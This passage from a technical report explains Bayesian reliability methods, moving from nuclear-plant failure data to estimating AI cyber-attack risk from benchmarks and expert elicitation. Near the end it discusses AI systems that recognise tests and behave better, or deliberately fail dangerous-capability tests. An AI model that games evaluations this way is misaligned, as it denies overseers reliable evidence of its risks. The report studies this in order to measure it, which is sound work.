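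They objected to the multiplier because the owners had chosen 4 by engineering judgment without testing it. They suggested checking it on the classes with plenty of data, which would not use the same data twice because the multiplier would then apply to other classes. In the draft's data, medium-voltage diesel generators failed to start 67 times in 2,346 demands (2.9%), about ten times the rate for installed generators, so the check would have shown that a multiplier of 4 was too low for that class. Medium-voltage combustion turbines failed 6 times in 158 demands (3.8%), below the 5.1% for installed turbines, so the multiplier was too high for them.

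The choice of installed equipment was questionable too. The owners used data on centrifugal pumps for pumps of a different design. Their rates for failures to run excluded the first hour or the initial loading period, when failures are more common, even though tests of portable equipment are usually short.

The table shows how much the prior affects the estimate for the low-voltage diesel generators, which failed to start twice in 27 demands. The owners' figure comes from their draft, and the others follow from the update rules given earlier.

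| Prior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|
| Installed generators, unadjusted (2020 update) | 0.24% |
| Owners' adjusted prior | 2.4% |
| Constrained, mean 4 times the installed mean | 3.6% |
| Constrained, mean 10 times the installed mean | 5.6% |
| Jeffreys | 8.9% |

Two failures in 27 demands barely change the unadjusted prior, so the owners had good reason to weaken it. Gentillon and colleagues compared the last four priors across all the sparse classes, and the Jeffreys prior gave the highest mean in nearly every case. They proposed, as one acceptable alternative to the owners' method, a constrained noninformative prior centred on some multiple of the installed mean. Corwin Atwood, one of the reviewers, had devised that type of prior. Using it would remove the need to tune E, but someone would still have to choose the multiple, and multiples of 4 and 10 would give substantially different priors.

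The NRC audited the data at the same time, and its *Regulatory Audit Summary* (2020) describes problems that no choice of prior could fix. The owners had no explicit definition of a failure, and had counted some starts as successes because battery charging cables were available. Overlapping monthly and annual tests may have led them to count the same start twice. Some equipment was probably run without a full load, which would hide certain failures. The auditors also asked whether other portable equipment would be a better source for the prior than installed equipment.

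The owners revised the report. They adopted written failure criteria, excluded events from before each site's FLEX programme, and merged the 16 classes into five. For diesel generators, failures to start fell only from 70 to 67, but demands fell from 2,549 to 1,549. The estimated failure probability is now 4.4%. After the merger, every class had enough data to do without a borrowed prior, so better grouping settled the argument about the multiplier in practice. A drawback of merging is that medium-voltage generators supply 94% of the demands and largely determine the estimate for the other two classes.

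Dividing the revised estimates by the 2015 means for installed equipment gives the multipliers that the owners would have needed:

| Portable equipment | Failure to start | Failure to run |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 15 | 7 |
| Combustion turbine generators | 0.6 | 2 |
| Diesel-driven pumps | 16 | 16 |
| Motor-driven pumps | 10 | 130 |
| Air compressors (compared with installed diesel ones) | 3 | 120 |

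Several of these ratios are based on only two to four failures. Degonish also warns that the data may include early defects that will disappear as the equipment ages. The mismatch in running time inflates some ratios in the right-hand column. But nine of the ten multipliers differ from 4 by more than a third, and most are higher. The NRC may not have accepted the new estimates. It made no regulatory decision at a December 2021 meeting with the owners, according to *Summary of the December 9, 2021, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Closed Meeting* (Fields, 2022).

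### What AI data lack

An analyst who takes a rate from cyberattacks without AI and applies a multiplier for attackers with AI is in much the same position as the owners. The multiplier should have its own distribution in the risk model, because a single number would leave out too much uncertainty. A lognormal fitted to the ten ratios above has a median of about 10 and an error factor of about 15. The analyst should also set the multiplier before looking at the data for the node, if possible using other kinds of attack for which the rates with and without AI are both known.

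AI has no failure database from which to estimate such ratios. Laws in California and the European Union now require the largest developers to report some serious incidents, but most victims of an attack have no duty to say whether AI was involved. Common definitions are further off. Nuclear analysts agree on whether to count a breaker as part of a pump, but reports of AI misuse do not consistently separate the AI model from its safeguards, its connected tools and the user's skill. A developer may change the model, safeguards or tools without changing the product's name.

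The lack of exposure counts is the most serious gap. Developers can count requests to their own systems but cannot reliably tell which ones belong to attacks, and nobody can count the uses of a model that people download and run themselves. Collecting data over a long period would not help much, since the systems in use at the start would be obsolete by the end. Capability evaluations are easier to record well because testers know which version they are testing, define success in advance and can log every attempt. A shared database of evaluation results could therefore meet all three requirements well before a database of real attacks does.

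## Pooling data across plants or AI models

When the owners of portable emergency equipment merged 16 classes into five, they assumed that every unit in a merged class fails at the same rate. The alternative was to estimate each class from its own data, but some classes had almost none. Analysts face this choice whenever they have only a few data points for each of several units, such as plants, pumps or AI models. A hierarchical model allows a middle course, partial pooling, in which each unit has its own parameter, estimated from both its own data and the other units' data.

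### Partial pooling and shrinkage

*Two-stage Bayesian models* (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2003) gives a small data set from ZEDB, a German reliability database for nuclear plants. The data cover 24,000 hours of observation of a component at each of twelve plants. One plant had seven failures, another had three, and five had none.

If all twelve plants share one failure rate, the best estimate is 18 failures in 288,000 hours, or about 63 per million hours. But at that rate, the chance that at least one of the twelve would record seven or more failures is only about 1%, so the plants probably differ. Estimating each plant's rate separately gives an implausible estimate of zero for five of them.

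The gamma-Poisson hierarchical model has three levels:

xᵢ ~ Poisson(λᵢtᵢ)  (failures at plant i in exposure tᵢ)
λᵢ ~ Gamma(α, β)  (rates across the population of plants)
(α, β) ~ hyperprior  (what the analyst believes about the population beforehand)

The sign ~ means "follows the distribution". The middle level links the plants. If the population distribution is narrow, the plants are nearly identical and the model pools their data almost completely. If it is wide, the estimate for each plant depends almost entirely on that plant's own data. The model estimates the width from the data for all the plants together.

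For given values of α and β, each plant updates by the gamma rule, and its posterior mean is a weighted average:

(α + x)/(β + t) = w × x/t + (1 − w) × α/β  where w = t/(t + β)

The weight w on the plant's own record grows with its exposure. For the twelve plants, the best-fitting population distribution is roughly Gamma(0.96, 15,300). Rounding this to Gamma(1, 16,000) keeps the arithmetic simple and gives w = 24,000/40,000, or 0.6.

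| Failures | Number of plants | Plant's own rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 2 | 42 | 50 |
| 2 | 3 | 83 | 75 |
| 3 | 1 | 125 | 100 |
| 7 | 1 | 292 | 200 |

The rates are per million hours. Every estimate moves 40% of the way towards the population mean of 63, which statisticians call shrinkage. Shrinkage lowers the estimate for the worst plant because a plant with seven failures has probably had some bad luck as well as a high rate. For a plant with only 2,000 hours of operation, the estimate would give the plant's own record 11% of the weight.

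### Empirical Bayes and its correction

The example used empirical Bayes, which estimates α and β from the data and then treats them as known. This makes the posteriors too narrow, because twelve plants are too few to estimate α and β precisely. The standard error of α is about 0.8, nearly as large as the estimate of 0.96.

In 1989, the statisticians Robert Kass and Duane Steffey proposed a correction that adds the missing uncertainty back:

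corrected variance ≈ variance with α and β fixed + variance of the posterior mean due to errors in α and β

To calculate the second term, the analyst works out how much the plant's posterior mean would change if α or β changed slightly, and combines this with the variances and covariance of the estimates of α and β. In the ZEDB example, the correction increases the standard deviation by about 12% for a plant with no failures and by about a quarter for the plant with seven. The analyst can then use a gamma distribution with the original mean and the larger variance.

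In 1987, Jussi Vaurio, a reliability engineer, proposed a simpler version that chooses the gamma prior by matching moments. Bunea and colleagues find it elegant, but it doesn't work if no plant has failed or if there are only two plants. They also object that most empirical Bayes methods use a plant's data twice, first to help estimate the prior and then to update it.

### Kaplan's two-stage method

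Stan Kaplan's 1983 two-stage method avoids this double use. The first stage estimates the population from every plant except the one of interest, and the second updates that estimate with the remaining plant's data. Kaplan modeled the population as lognormal and represented uncertainty about it with a hyperprior.

The result depends heavily on whether the analyst carries that uncertainty into the second stage. Suppose the plant of interest is the one with seven failures. The other eleven plants had eleven failures in total, with about as much variation between plants as chance alone would produce, so their best-fitting population is narrow, near Gamma(6.5, 156,000). Updating this single distribution gives the seven-failure plant a rate of 75 per million hours, compared with 200 when its own data were also used to estimate the population. However, wider populations fit the eleven plants almost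 equally well. If the analyst keeps all the plausible populations, the seven failures shift weight back to the wider ones.

With the whole range kept, the two-stage calculation is

p(λ₀ | all data) ∝ p(x₀ | λ₀) × ∫ p(λ₀ | α, β) p(α, β | other plants) dα dβ

where the subscript 0 marks the plant of interest. This is the same posterior that full hierarchical Bayes gives for that plant. The NRC handbook nevertheless says that full hierarchical Bayes should replace the two-stage method. It estimates the population and all the plants in a single calculation, where each plant's data enter only once, so there is no double use to avoid. The two-stage method needs a separate run for each plant and compares each one with a slightly different population. It also gives no joint distribution, which an analyst needs to add up risk across plants, because an error in the estimated population affects all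 of them.

### The dispute over ZEDB

ZEDB continued to use a two-stage model. Bunea and colleagues, including Günter Becker, who had worked on ZEDB's method, wrote their own software to check the model. They considered the two-stage approach valid, but their results for gamma populations did not always match ZEDB's. For one plant in a set of three, they calculated a 5th percentile of 37 per million hours, compared with 121 in ZEDB's calculation.

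They traced the problem to the range of α and β over which the computer integrates. If both parameters grow in proportion, the mean rate stays the same and the plants' rates become more alike. The data never rule this out completely, so the likelihood forms a long ridge with no natural cut-off. Earlier work at Delft University of Technology had found that different cut-offs could change the median and the 95th percentile by a factor of five.

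For the twelve plants, the likelihood peaks at the fitted values given above and levels off along the ridge at about one-eighteenth of that peak, although Bunea and colleagues write that it has no maximum. They cut β off at 5,000 hours, well below the best-fitting 15,300. That cut-off left at least 83% of the weight on the plant's own record, whereas the best fit would leave 61%. This is probably part of the reason their 90% interval for one of the twelve plants, 28 to 206 per million hours, was wider than ZEDB's 33 to 130.

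Using a lognormal population distribution gave the likelihood a clear peak for the twelve plants, which Bunea and colleagues consider a significant advantage. It did not help with the set of three plants, for which the likelihood was highest at parameter values that made the plants identical.

Eduard Hofer separately objected that two-stage models assume the wrong chance mechanism, and he proposed another formula. Bunea and colleagues reply that Hofer's derivation treats the plants' rates as independent at one point and as linked through a common population at another. If the rates were independent, data from other plants would be irrelevant, so there would be no reason to pool them.

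### Auxiliary feedwater and the shape of the population

The choice of population distribution matters most for units that have never failed. The NRC handbook shows this by fitting two distributions to the same data on failures of auxiliary feedwater, the backup system that supplies water to a reactor's steam generators when the main supply stops. For plants with no failures, the 5th percentile of the failure probability is near 10⁻¹⁵ with a beta distribution and near 5 × 10⁻⁴ with a logistic-normal distribution, in which the log-odds are normally distributed.

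This is the same lower-tail artefact as in the pipe-break example, except that no one deliberately chose the extreme prior. If most plants have no failures and a few have several, the best-fitting beta distribution may have a first parameter far below 1. A 5th percentile of 10⁻¹⁵ requires a first parameter of about 0.1. Pooling more plants would not necessarily help, because the beta formula would still determine the lower tail.

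### How well pooled estimates predict later failures

Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, tested nine methods on US plant records. They used data from 1998 to 2000 to estimate failure rates for five types of component, and compared the estimates with each plant's record from 2001 to 2015.

Two methods that shrink the estimates and the simple industry average did best on average. Their typical errors were sometimes only half those of estimates from the plant's own three-year record. The industry average's success is surprising because a statistical test had shown that the plants differ. Three years of data were evidently enough to detect differences among plants but not to show reliably which plants were worse. The Jeffreys and constrained noninformative priors, applied to each plant alone, had the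 largest errors.

The gains were uneven, however. For motor-driven pumps, the best empirical Bayes method did worse than the plant's own record at 33 of 99 plants. Across all five components, it did worse in 75 of 218 cases. Pooling can reduce accuracy most at plants with unusually high failure rates, because shrinkage pulls their estimates down towards those of other plants. Gribok and colleagues therefore recommend pooling to improve accuracy across the industry, but advise anyone interested in a particular plant to consider other methods too. This advice matters for safety analysts, who often care most about a plant or AI model that is far from average.

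### Hierarchical models of AI evaluations

Researchers applied hierarchical models to machine learning before current AI systems existed. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) compared pairs of classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) on many data sets at once. This joint analysis had smaller estimation errors than the usual separate averages.

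At the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, extended the approach to evaluations of language models. Evaluation data have several layers: repeated attempts at a task, tasks within a subject, subjects within a broader domain, and all of these for each AI model. In simplified form, their analysis is

log-odds of success = overall level + effect of the AI model + effect of the task

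with each set of effects drawn from its own distribution. A low score on one reasoning test then lowers the estimate for another, as far as the data suggest that the two go together.

This structure could also help with the correlated nodes in an attack model, because it avoids estimating a separate correlation for every pair of steps. If one shared term represents the AI system's general skill, a single parameter controls how much a failure at one step lowers the estimates for the others. This requires assuming that all the steps depend on that skill to a similar degree.

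In one example, *HiBayES* shows how unequal numbers of questions per subject affect an overall score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all the questions gives 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. The hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two subjects' scores and has a much wider interval.

In another example, four AI models each made about ten attempts at each task in GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, so a distribution that lets the success probability vary from task to task fitted much better than an ordinary binomial. Repeated attempts at one task therefore provide little information about performance on other tasks. If the correlation between attempts at one task is 0.9, ten attempts provide about as much information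 about the average task as 1.1 attempts at separate tasks. For the same reason, the ten runs on a single cyber range described earlier provide little evidence about other networks.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. But two of their three examples have at least 257 questions per subject, and in those the pooled estimates for individual subjects stay close to the raw scores. They do not check the estimates against later results the way Gribok and colleagues did for plants.

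Other work has changed the structure. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups similar prompts so that near-duplicates do not count as separate evidence. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises HiBayES for leaving out the operational profile, or how often each kind of task arises in real use. An average over benchmark questions predicts reliability only if users ask for a similar mix of tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) applies the method to a human trial, pooling results across five laboratory tasks.

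Pooling is not always necessary. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt an independent beta posterior and reports useful results. This is reasonable when testers can cheaply run more attempts on the most uncertain prompts, but less practical for an agent evaluation in which a single task costs hundreds of dollars.

### Exchangeability and successive AI models

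Partial pooling assumes that the units are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst's beliefs about their parameters would stay the same if someone swapped the labels. The parameters may differ greatly, as long as the analyst has no reason beforehand to expect any particular unit's to be higher. Twelve plants of similar design and age may well meet this condition. If half of them had an older pump, they would not meet it, and the analyst should include pump type in the model.

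Successive generations of AI models violate the exchangeability assumption, because analysts expect newer models to be more capable. In an invented example, four generations succeed at an attack step 5%, 12%, 27% and 50% of the time, a rise of about one unit of log-odds per generation. If the analyst treats the generations as exchangeable, the central prediction for the fifth is the average log-odds, which corresponds to 18%. Continuing the trend gives 73%. A few trials of the fifth model would not fully correct the 18% prediction, because shrinkage would still pull the estimate towards the success rates of its weaker predecessors. For dangerous capabilities, this error makes the newest model look safer than it is.

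The remedy is to put the expected improvement into the model as a regression:

log-odds of success for AI model i = a + b × zᵢ + uᵢ  uᵢ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

Here z is the release date or a score for general capability, and u is an AI model's departure from the trend. The analyst now has to assume only that the departures are exchangeable. Estimates shrink towards the trend line, so the estimate for a new model with few trials starts from the trend's value at its release date or capability score.

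A capability score is usually the better predictor, since developers release small models alongside their strongest ones. The score has to come from tests other than the one being predicted, or the same successes would count twice. Extrapolation is risky with either predictor, because four data points give a poor estimate of a slope and a new training method could break the trend. *HiBayES* lists predicting an untested AI model from others in its family as future work, so it provides no evidence on how well this would work.

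### When there are few units to compare

How much to pool depends on how much rates vary between units, and that variation can be estimated well only with many units. Bunea and colleagues explain that with about ten plants, the hyperprior continues to affect the result however long each plant operates. Longer records make each plant's rate more certain, but there are still only about ten rates from which to estimate the population.

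They tested this with lognormal populations and four hyperpriors, all versions of Jeffreys' rule. When there are two parameters, the analyst must still choose which quantities to apply the rule to, and each version comes from a different choice. The table gives the lowest and highest results for the plant of interest, per million hours.

| Data set | Failures and total hours | Posterior median | 95th percentile |
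|---|---|---|---|
| 12 plants | 18 in 288,000 | 55 to 61 | 102 to 122 |
| 6 plants | 4 in 54,000 | 20 to 77 | 83 to 138 |
| 3 plants | 1 in 17,000 | 33 to 69 | 79 to 250 |

The choice hardly matters with twelve plants, but with six it changes the median by a factor of almost four. The smaller sets also contain fewer failures, which accounts for some of the difference. Changing the population distribution from lognormal to gamma has an even larger effect on the set of three plants, raising the median to between 175 and 212.

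Comparisons of AI models often include only two or three. In the 32-step cyber range, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten in its later evaluation. The table shows approximate partially pooled estimates for different values of τ, the standard deviation of the log-odds of success across AI models.

| Spread τ | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
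|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 48% |
| 1 | 27% | 54% |
| 2 | 22% | 58% |

If AI models have an average success rate of 50%, a spread of 0.1 means that a model's rate typically differs from that average by 2 or 3 percentage points. On that assumption, the estimated difference between the two systems is practically zero. With a spread of 2, the estimates stay close to the raw scores. Data from only two systems are not enough to determine which assumption is right.

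Luettgau and colleagues use the table's value of 0.1 in their comparison of two AI models, as the scale of a half-normal prior on the spread between models. They use the same prior for domains and subdomains. In a similar example, whose priors they describe as mildly informative, the coding and reasoning scores each lie about 0.9 from their midpoint in log-odds, nine times the scale of the prior. That example had thousands of questions, enough to override the prior, but ten attempts per model would not be enough. Using these settings for a small agent evaluation would therefore mean assuming in advance that the systems were nearly equal.

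Public benchmarks may be a better source for the spread, because researchers have results from many systems. *BayesAME* (2026), a method for evaluating AI models with few test questions, uses results from 44 to 448 models per benchmark. That is enough to estimate a spread well, although AI models may differ more in their ability to carry out a long cyberattack than in their answers to exam questions. The analyst can start with the benchmark spread, then repeat the calculation with a spread at least twice as large.

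The same limit applies to the simulated experts in SaferAI's models, all of which came from a single language model. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) treats each language model's answers as the truth plus a bias particular to that model, plus random variation between repeated answers. If the biases have variance B, the variance of an estimate pooled across M language models cannot fall below B/M, however many answers each one generates. Adding simulated experts from the same language model would therefore not reduce its bias, and B cannot be estimated from one language model's answers alone. Adding a second developer's model may not help much either. On one data set, the average answers from two developers' models had a correlation of 0.985, about as high as between repeated answers from one model.

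## From evaluation scores to the probability of harm

A hierarchical model can estimate how often an AI system solves a certain kind of test task. A risk model needs a harm parameter θ, such as the probability that criminals with access to the system get working malware into a company's network. To estimate θ from a score s, analysts can either ask experts what θ would be if a system reached that score, which gives p(θ | s) directly, or write a likelihood for the score, p(s | θ), and apply Bayes' theorem.

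SaferAI's models use direct elicitation at five levels of benchmark difficulty. In their question to the experts, Murray and colleagues count a system as having reached a level if it solves the corresponding task more than nine times in ten and mostly fails at harder ones. An expert's answer already includes a view of how well test results carry over to real attacks, so the analyst does not have to model that separately.

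Without a likelihood, however, the analyst has no rule for adding evidence. Each step depends on only one benchmark. To add a result from a cyber range, someone has to go back to the experts, and eliciting a single scenario took SaferAI eight weeks and about $10,000. Nine successes in ten attempts also give the same estimate as 900 in 1,000, unless the analyst enters a distribution over scores, which the models allow. No score can count against the experts' mapping, because it assigns a value to every score. A likelihood predicts scores, so a very surprising score can reveal a mistake in the model.

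In principle, an analyst could recover the likelihood from the experts' answers, since p(s | θ) is proportional to p(θ | s)/p(θ). The analyst would also need p(θ), each expert's distribution for θ before learning the score. SaferAI's baseline cannot serve as p(θ) because it describes attackers without useful AI, while p(θ) must describe attackers who have an AI system of unknown ability.

### The Cybench pilot

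SaferAI first tried direct elicitation on a single step of a cyberattack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked how likely a cybercrime group was to develop and deploy malware after its targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company had worked. Professional forecasters had estimated this probability at 25% without AI.

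To describe the AI system's ability, the researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from hacking competitions. Cybench measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked about an AI system that could solve that puzzle but none harder.

Seven of the twenty invited experts answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. The researchers removed the answers of two experts who had misread the question. The experts worked in two groups, with seven and a half minutes per task to estimate alone, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

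The experts estimated that the AI systems of the time raised the probability from 25% to 30–35%, and that a system able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. Much of the spread in the second range came from disagreement between the two groups. On the fourth task, the three published answers from one group were 55%, 60% and 60%, and the two from the other were both 33%. The first group thought many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from such a system. The other thought puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware development is messy and few criminals know how to use an AI system well. The discussions may have widened the disagreement, since experts talked only within their own group and one raised their answer from 40% to 55% afterwards.

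The researchers fitted a curve by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to estimate values between the five tasks. MCMC samples possible curves in proportion to their posterior probability, moving randomly from one to the next, so the sampled curves approximate the posterior distribution. Tasks on which the experts disagreed more had less influence on the curve. The calculation is Bayesian, but its data are the experts' answers, so the interval around the curve describes uncertainty about the experts' average and does not draw on data from real attacks.

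The horizontal axis is also a problem, because a smooth rising curve hides cases where estimates fall as tasks get longer. One expert's estimate fell from 45% for a 42-minute task to 40% for a 123-minute one, because the longer task seemed more tedious than creative.

### BountyBench and direct estimates of damage

SaferAI's nine later risk models added BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. The experts' estimates rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest tasks on BountyBench than on Cybench, and modelled risk also responded more to BountyBench. Murray and colleagues call the reasons inconclusive, since the five BountyBench tasks may simply cover a wider range of difficulty. Greater realism could also explain the difference, because flaws in real software resemble the ones that attackers exploit. The best AI systems they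 considered in late 2025 had solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, so they had more room to improve on BountyBench.

The models also use the two benchmarks for different steps, with Cybench mainly informing those that involve cryptography or creative use of tools and BountyBench informing those that exploit flaws in production systems. To separate the effect of realism from these other differences, SaferAI would have to ask the same experts about the same step with both benchmarks, using tasks of similar difficulty.

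When SaferAI presented the models online in 2026, one commenter argued that experts should study a detailed description of the AI system and then estimate the annual damage directly. The commenter thought benchmark scores were not very informative about the impact of a system such as Claude Mythos Preview. Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and damage also leaves out reactions that could dominate the total. Very profitable kinds of attack will attract more attackers, and heavy losses will lead defenders to spend more. The commenter was also suspicious of easy agreement on narrow questions. If experts agree on all of them but still disagree about the total, the disagreement lies in how the model combines the answers, which the modellers decided themselves.

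The SaferAI authors replied by repeating their case for narrow questions. They added that studies from 1988 to 1996 had favoured breaking estimates into parts, and that experts asked for a single damage figure might each imagine a different attack. They agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and that the models leave out how attackers and defenders react. They said they would like to elicit both kinds of estimate and use the overall one to calibrate the detailed one, but had lacked the time and money.

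The commenter's point about missing reactions is strong because better estimates of the individual steps would not fix the omission. But an expert who estimates total damage still has to judge what the test results mean for real attacks. That judgment becomes harder to inspect, and an analyst who later gets evidence about one step has no estimate of that step to update.

### Building a likelihood for a score

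Suppose that testers simulate the malware step many times, with and without an AI system, and find that the system multiplies the odds of success by 2.7. On a natural log scale this is an increase of 1.0. The risk model needs θ, the corresponding increase for real criminals. Three gaps separate the two numbers:

- **Score and capability.** A limited number of trials gives a noisy estimate of what the system can do in the simulation.
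- **Capability and help.** Criminals may use the system less skilfully than the testers, or fail to get around its safeguards.
- **Help and harm.** Real defenders may stop malware that works in a simulation, or have weaknesses that the simulation lacked.

With c for the system's capability and h for the help it gives a real actor, the likelihood averages over everything nobody observed:

p(s | θ) = ∫∫ p(s | c) p(c | h) p(h | θ) dc dh

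If all four quantities are on the same log scale and the gaps are normal and independent, this reduces to a sum:

s = θ + t + e  t ~ Normal(0, δ²)  e ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here e is the sampling error, and t is the transfer error, the difference between the effect in the test and the effect on real harm. The transfer error combines the gap between a model's capability and the help it provides with the gap between that help and harm. If these gaps are independent and have standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.5, t would have a standard deviation of about 0.8.

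The posterior mean is again a weighted average. If the prior has mean m and variance v,

posterior mean = w × s + (1 − w) × m  where w = v/(v + δ² + σ²)

Suppose a prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and an evaluation gives a result of 1.0 with a sampling error of 0.1. With a transfer error of 0.8, the weight on the result is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.64 + 0.01), and the posterior mean is 0.28. An analyst who ignored the transfer error would get 0.96. If the chance of success without AI is 25%, these posterior means correspond to chances of 31% and 47%. The 95% intervals differ even more, running from 16% to 50% with the transfer error and from 42% to 51% without it.

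### Why more test items do not remove transfer error

More trials reduce σ but leave δ unchanged. The table assumes that 100 trials give the sampling error of 0.1.

| Trials | Sampling error | Posterior mean with transfer error | Posterior mean without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

After the first ten trials, further trials add almost nothing. Murray and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the pilot without using the formula. They called the problem an "inference gap" and wrote that "building more CTFs won't help" (CTFs are capture-the-flag tasks, the kind of puzzle in Cybench). They recommended tests closer to the real risk, and combinations of tests whose weaknesses are independent.

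The formula shows how much independence matters. If a second evaluation also gives 1.0 and its transfer error is independent of the first's, the posterior mean rises from 0.28 to 0.43. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, as they might for two sets of similar puzzles, it rises only to 0.30.

The analyst still has to choose δ. Disagreement among experts gives a rough idea of its size. The five answers to the fourth Cybench task have a standard deviation of about 0.6 in log-odds, although the experts were all considering the same hypothetical ability. This figure excludes errors that all the experts share, so the true value may be higher. The transfer error may also have a nonzero mean, for example if tests usually overstate what an AI system can do for real users. Trials with people can measure part of that bias. An analyst who uses an expert's answer in place of the evaluation result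 should not apply the full transfer error to it, because the expert has presumably discounted the score already.

### Equal scores and unequal work

Ordinary office work offers some evidence on the size of transfer error because people can grade it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AI models on tasks from the jobs of staff at Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

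In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an earlier round with a different result. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had similar index scores, 164 and 166, and both averaged 65% on the work tasks. An analyst with only the October results could have concluded that the index predicts real work very well.

The November gap is about 0.9 in log-odds. If each system's transfer error is independent with standard deviation δ, two systems with equal scores will typically differ by δ√2, so δ is about 0.6. Including the October pair, which did not differ, lowers this to about 0.45. Two pairs from the same two developers are very little data, and percentages on a grading rubric are not quite success probabilities. The comparison also excludes any error common to both systems, which cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. δ could well be larger for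 criminal use, since no one in Epoch's tasks is trying to stop the work.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why AI systems perform differently on benchmarks and in real work. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and set the difficulty by what earlier systems could do, and developers often train their systems for the test. Combining benchmarks into one number can also hide differences between fields. As Lee notes in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra had a higher overall index than Claude Fable 5.1 but scored lower on software engineering (164 against 167). For an attack step that consists mostly of programming, the overall index would rank the two models in the wrong order. An analyst can avoid this part of the error by using the score for the relevant field.

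### Saturated tests, weak tests and recognised tests

The normal likelihood assumes that higher capability always makes a higher score more likely, which stops being true at the top of a benchmark. A perfect score on 40 tasks makes success rates below 93% implausible, but it does little to distinguish between very high rates, since its probability is 67% at a success rate of 99% and 96% at 99.9%. A system that barely solves the hardest task and one that solves it easily will get almost the same score. The likelihood is nearly flat above the ceiling, so the posterior there has the shape of the prior, as it did for very low accident rates after a record without accidents.

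Direct elicitation makes this loss easy to overlook. In SaferAI's models, a system that can only just solve every benchmark task gets the same risk estimate as any stronger system. Murray and colleagues therefore select only benchmarks on which the best systems score well below the maximum, but such benchmarks do not stay hard for long. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% the following year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

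Weak testing distorts the likelihood for low scores, which may reflect the test set-up more than the system. In the Cybench paper's tests, eight AI models solved no task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, unless they had guidance. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested five models, including three of those eight, with its own supporting software. Each reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks that had taken the fastest human team up to 32 minutes.

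An analyst can allow for this by assigning a probability that the test could not have shown success. In the earlier example, five failures reduced an expert's estimate for an attack step from 20% to 13%. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the set-up was too weak for the system to succeed at all. The probability of five failures for a system whose true success rate is 50% then rises from 3% to 32%. This makes the failures much weaker evidence, so the estimate falls only to 17%.

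A further distortion arises if an AI system recognises a test and behaves better than it would in use. Suppose it misbehaves at rate θ in use but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises a fraction d of tests. Then

p(no misbehaviour in n tests | θ) ≈ exp(−n(1 − d)θ)

Tests that the system recognises as tests add nothing to the exposure. If it recognises 90% of 10,000 tests, a clean record counts as only 1,000 tests, and the upper bound from the rule of three rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If it recognises every test, the likelihood is flat, so good behaviour provides no information about θ. The same applies to a system that deliberately fails tests of dangerous capabilities.

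### Forecasting rare behaviour from test samples

Recent methods let researchers learn more from each test about how an AI system will behave in use. They estimate how often the system produces harmful outputs. Such outputs are only one step toward harm, but the estimates can replace some of the judgment in p(s | θ) with measurement.

Judging a model by a single response to each test question can be very misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small AI models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely response. When it gave 10,000 responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

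So many responses are expensive, and Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample from that version, and correct for the alteration:

estimated probability of harm = average of [1 if harmful, 0 if not] × p(original)/p(unsafe)

The ratio compares how likely each version was to produce the response. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, while ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful response.

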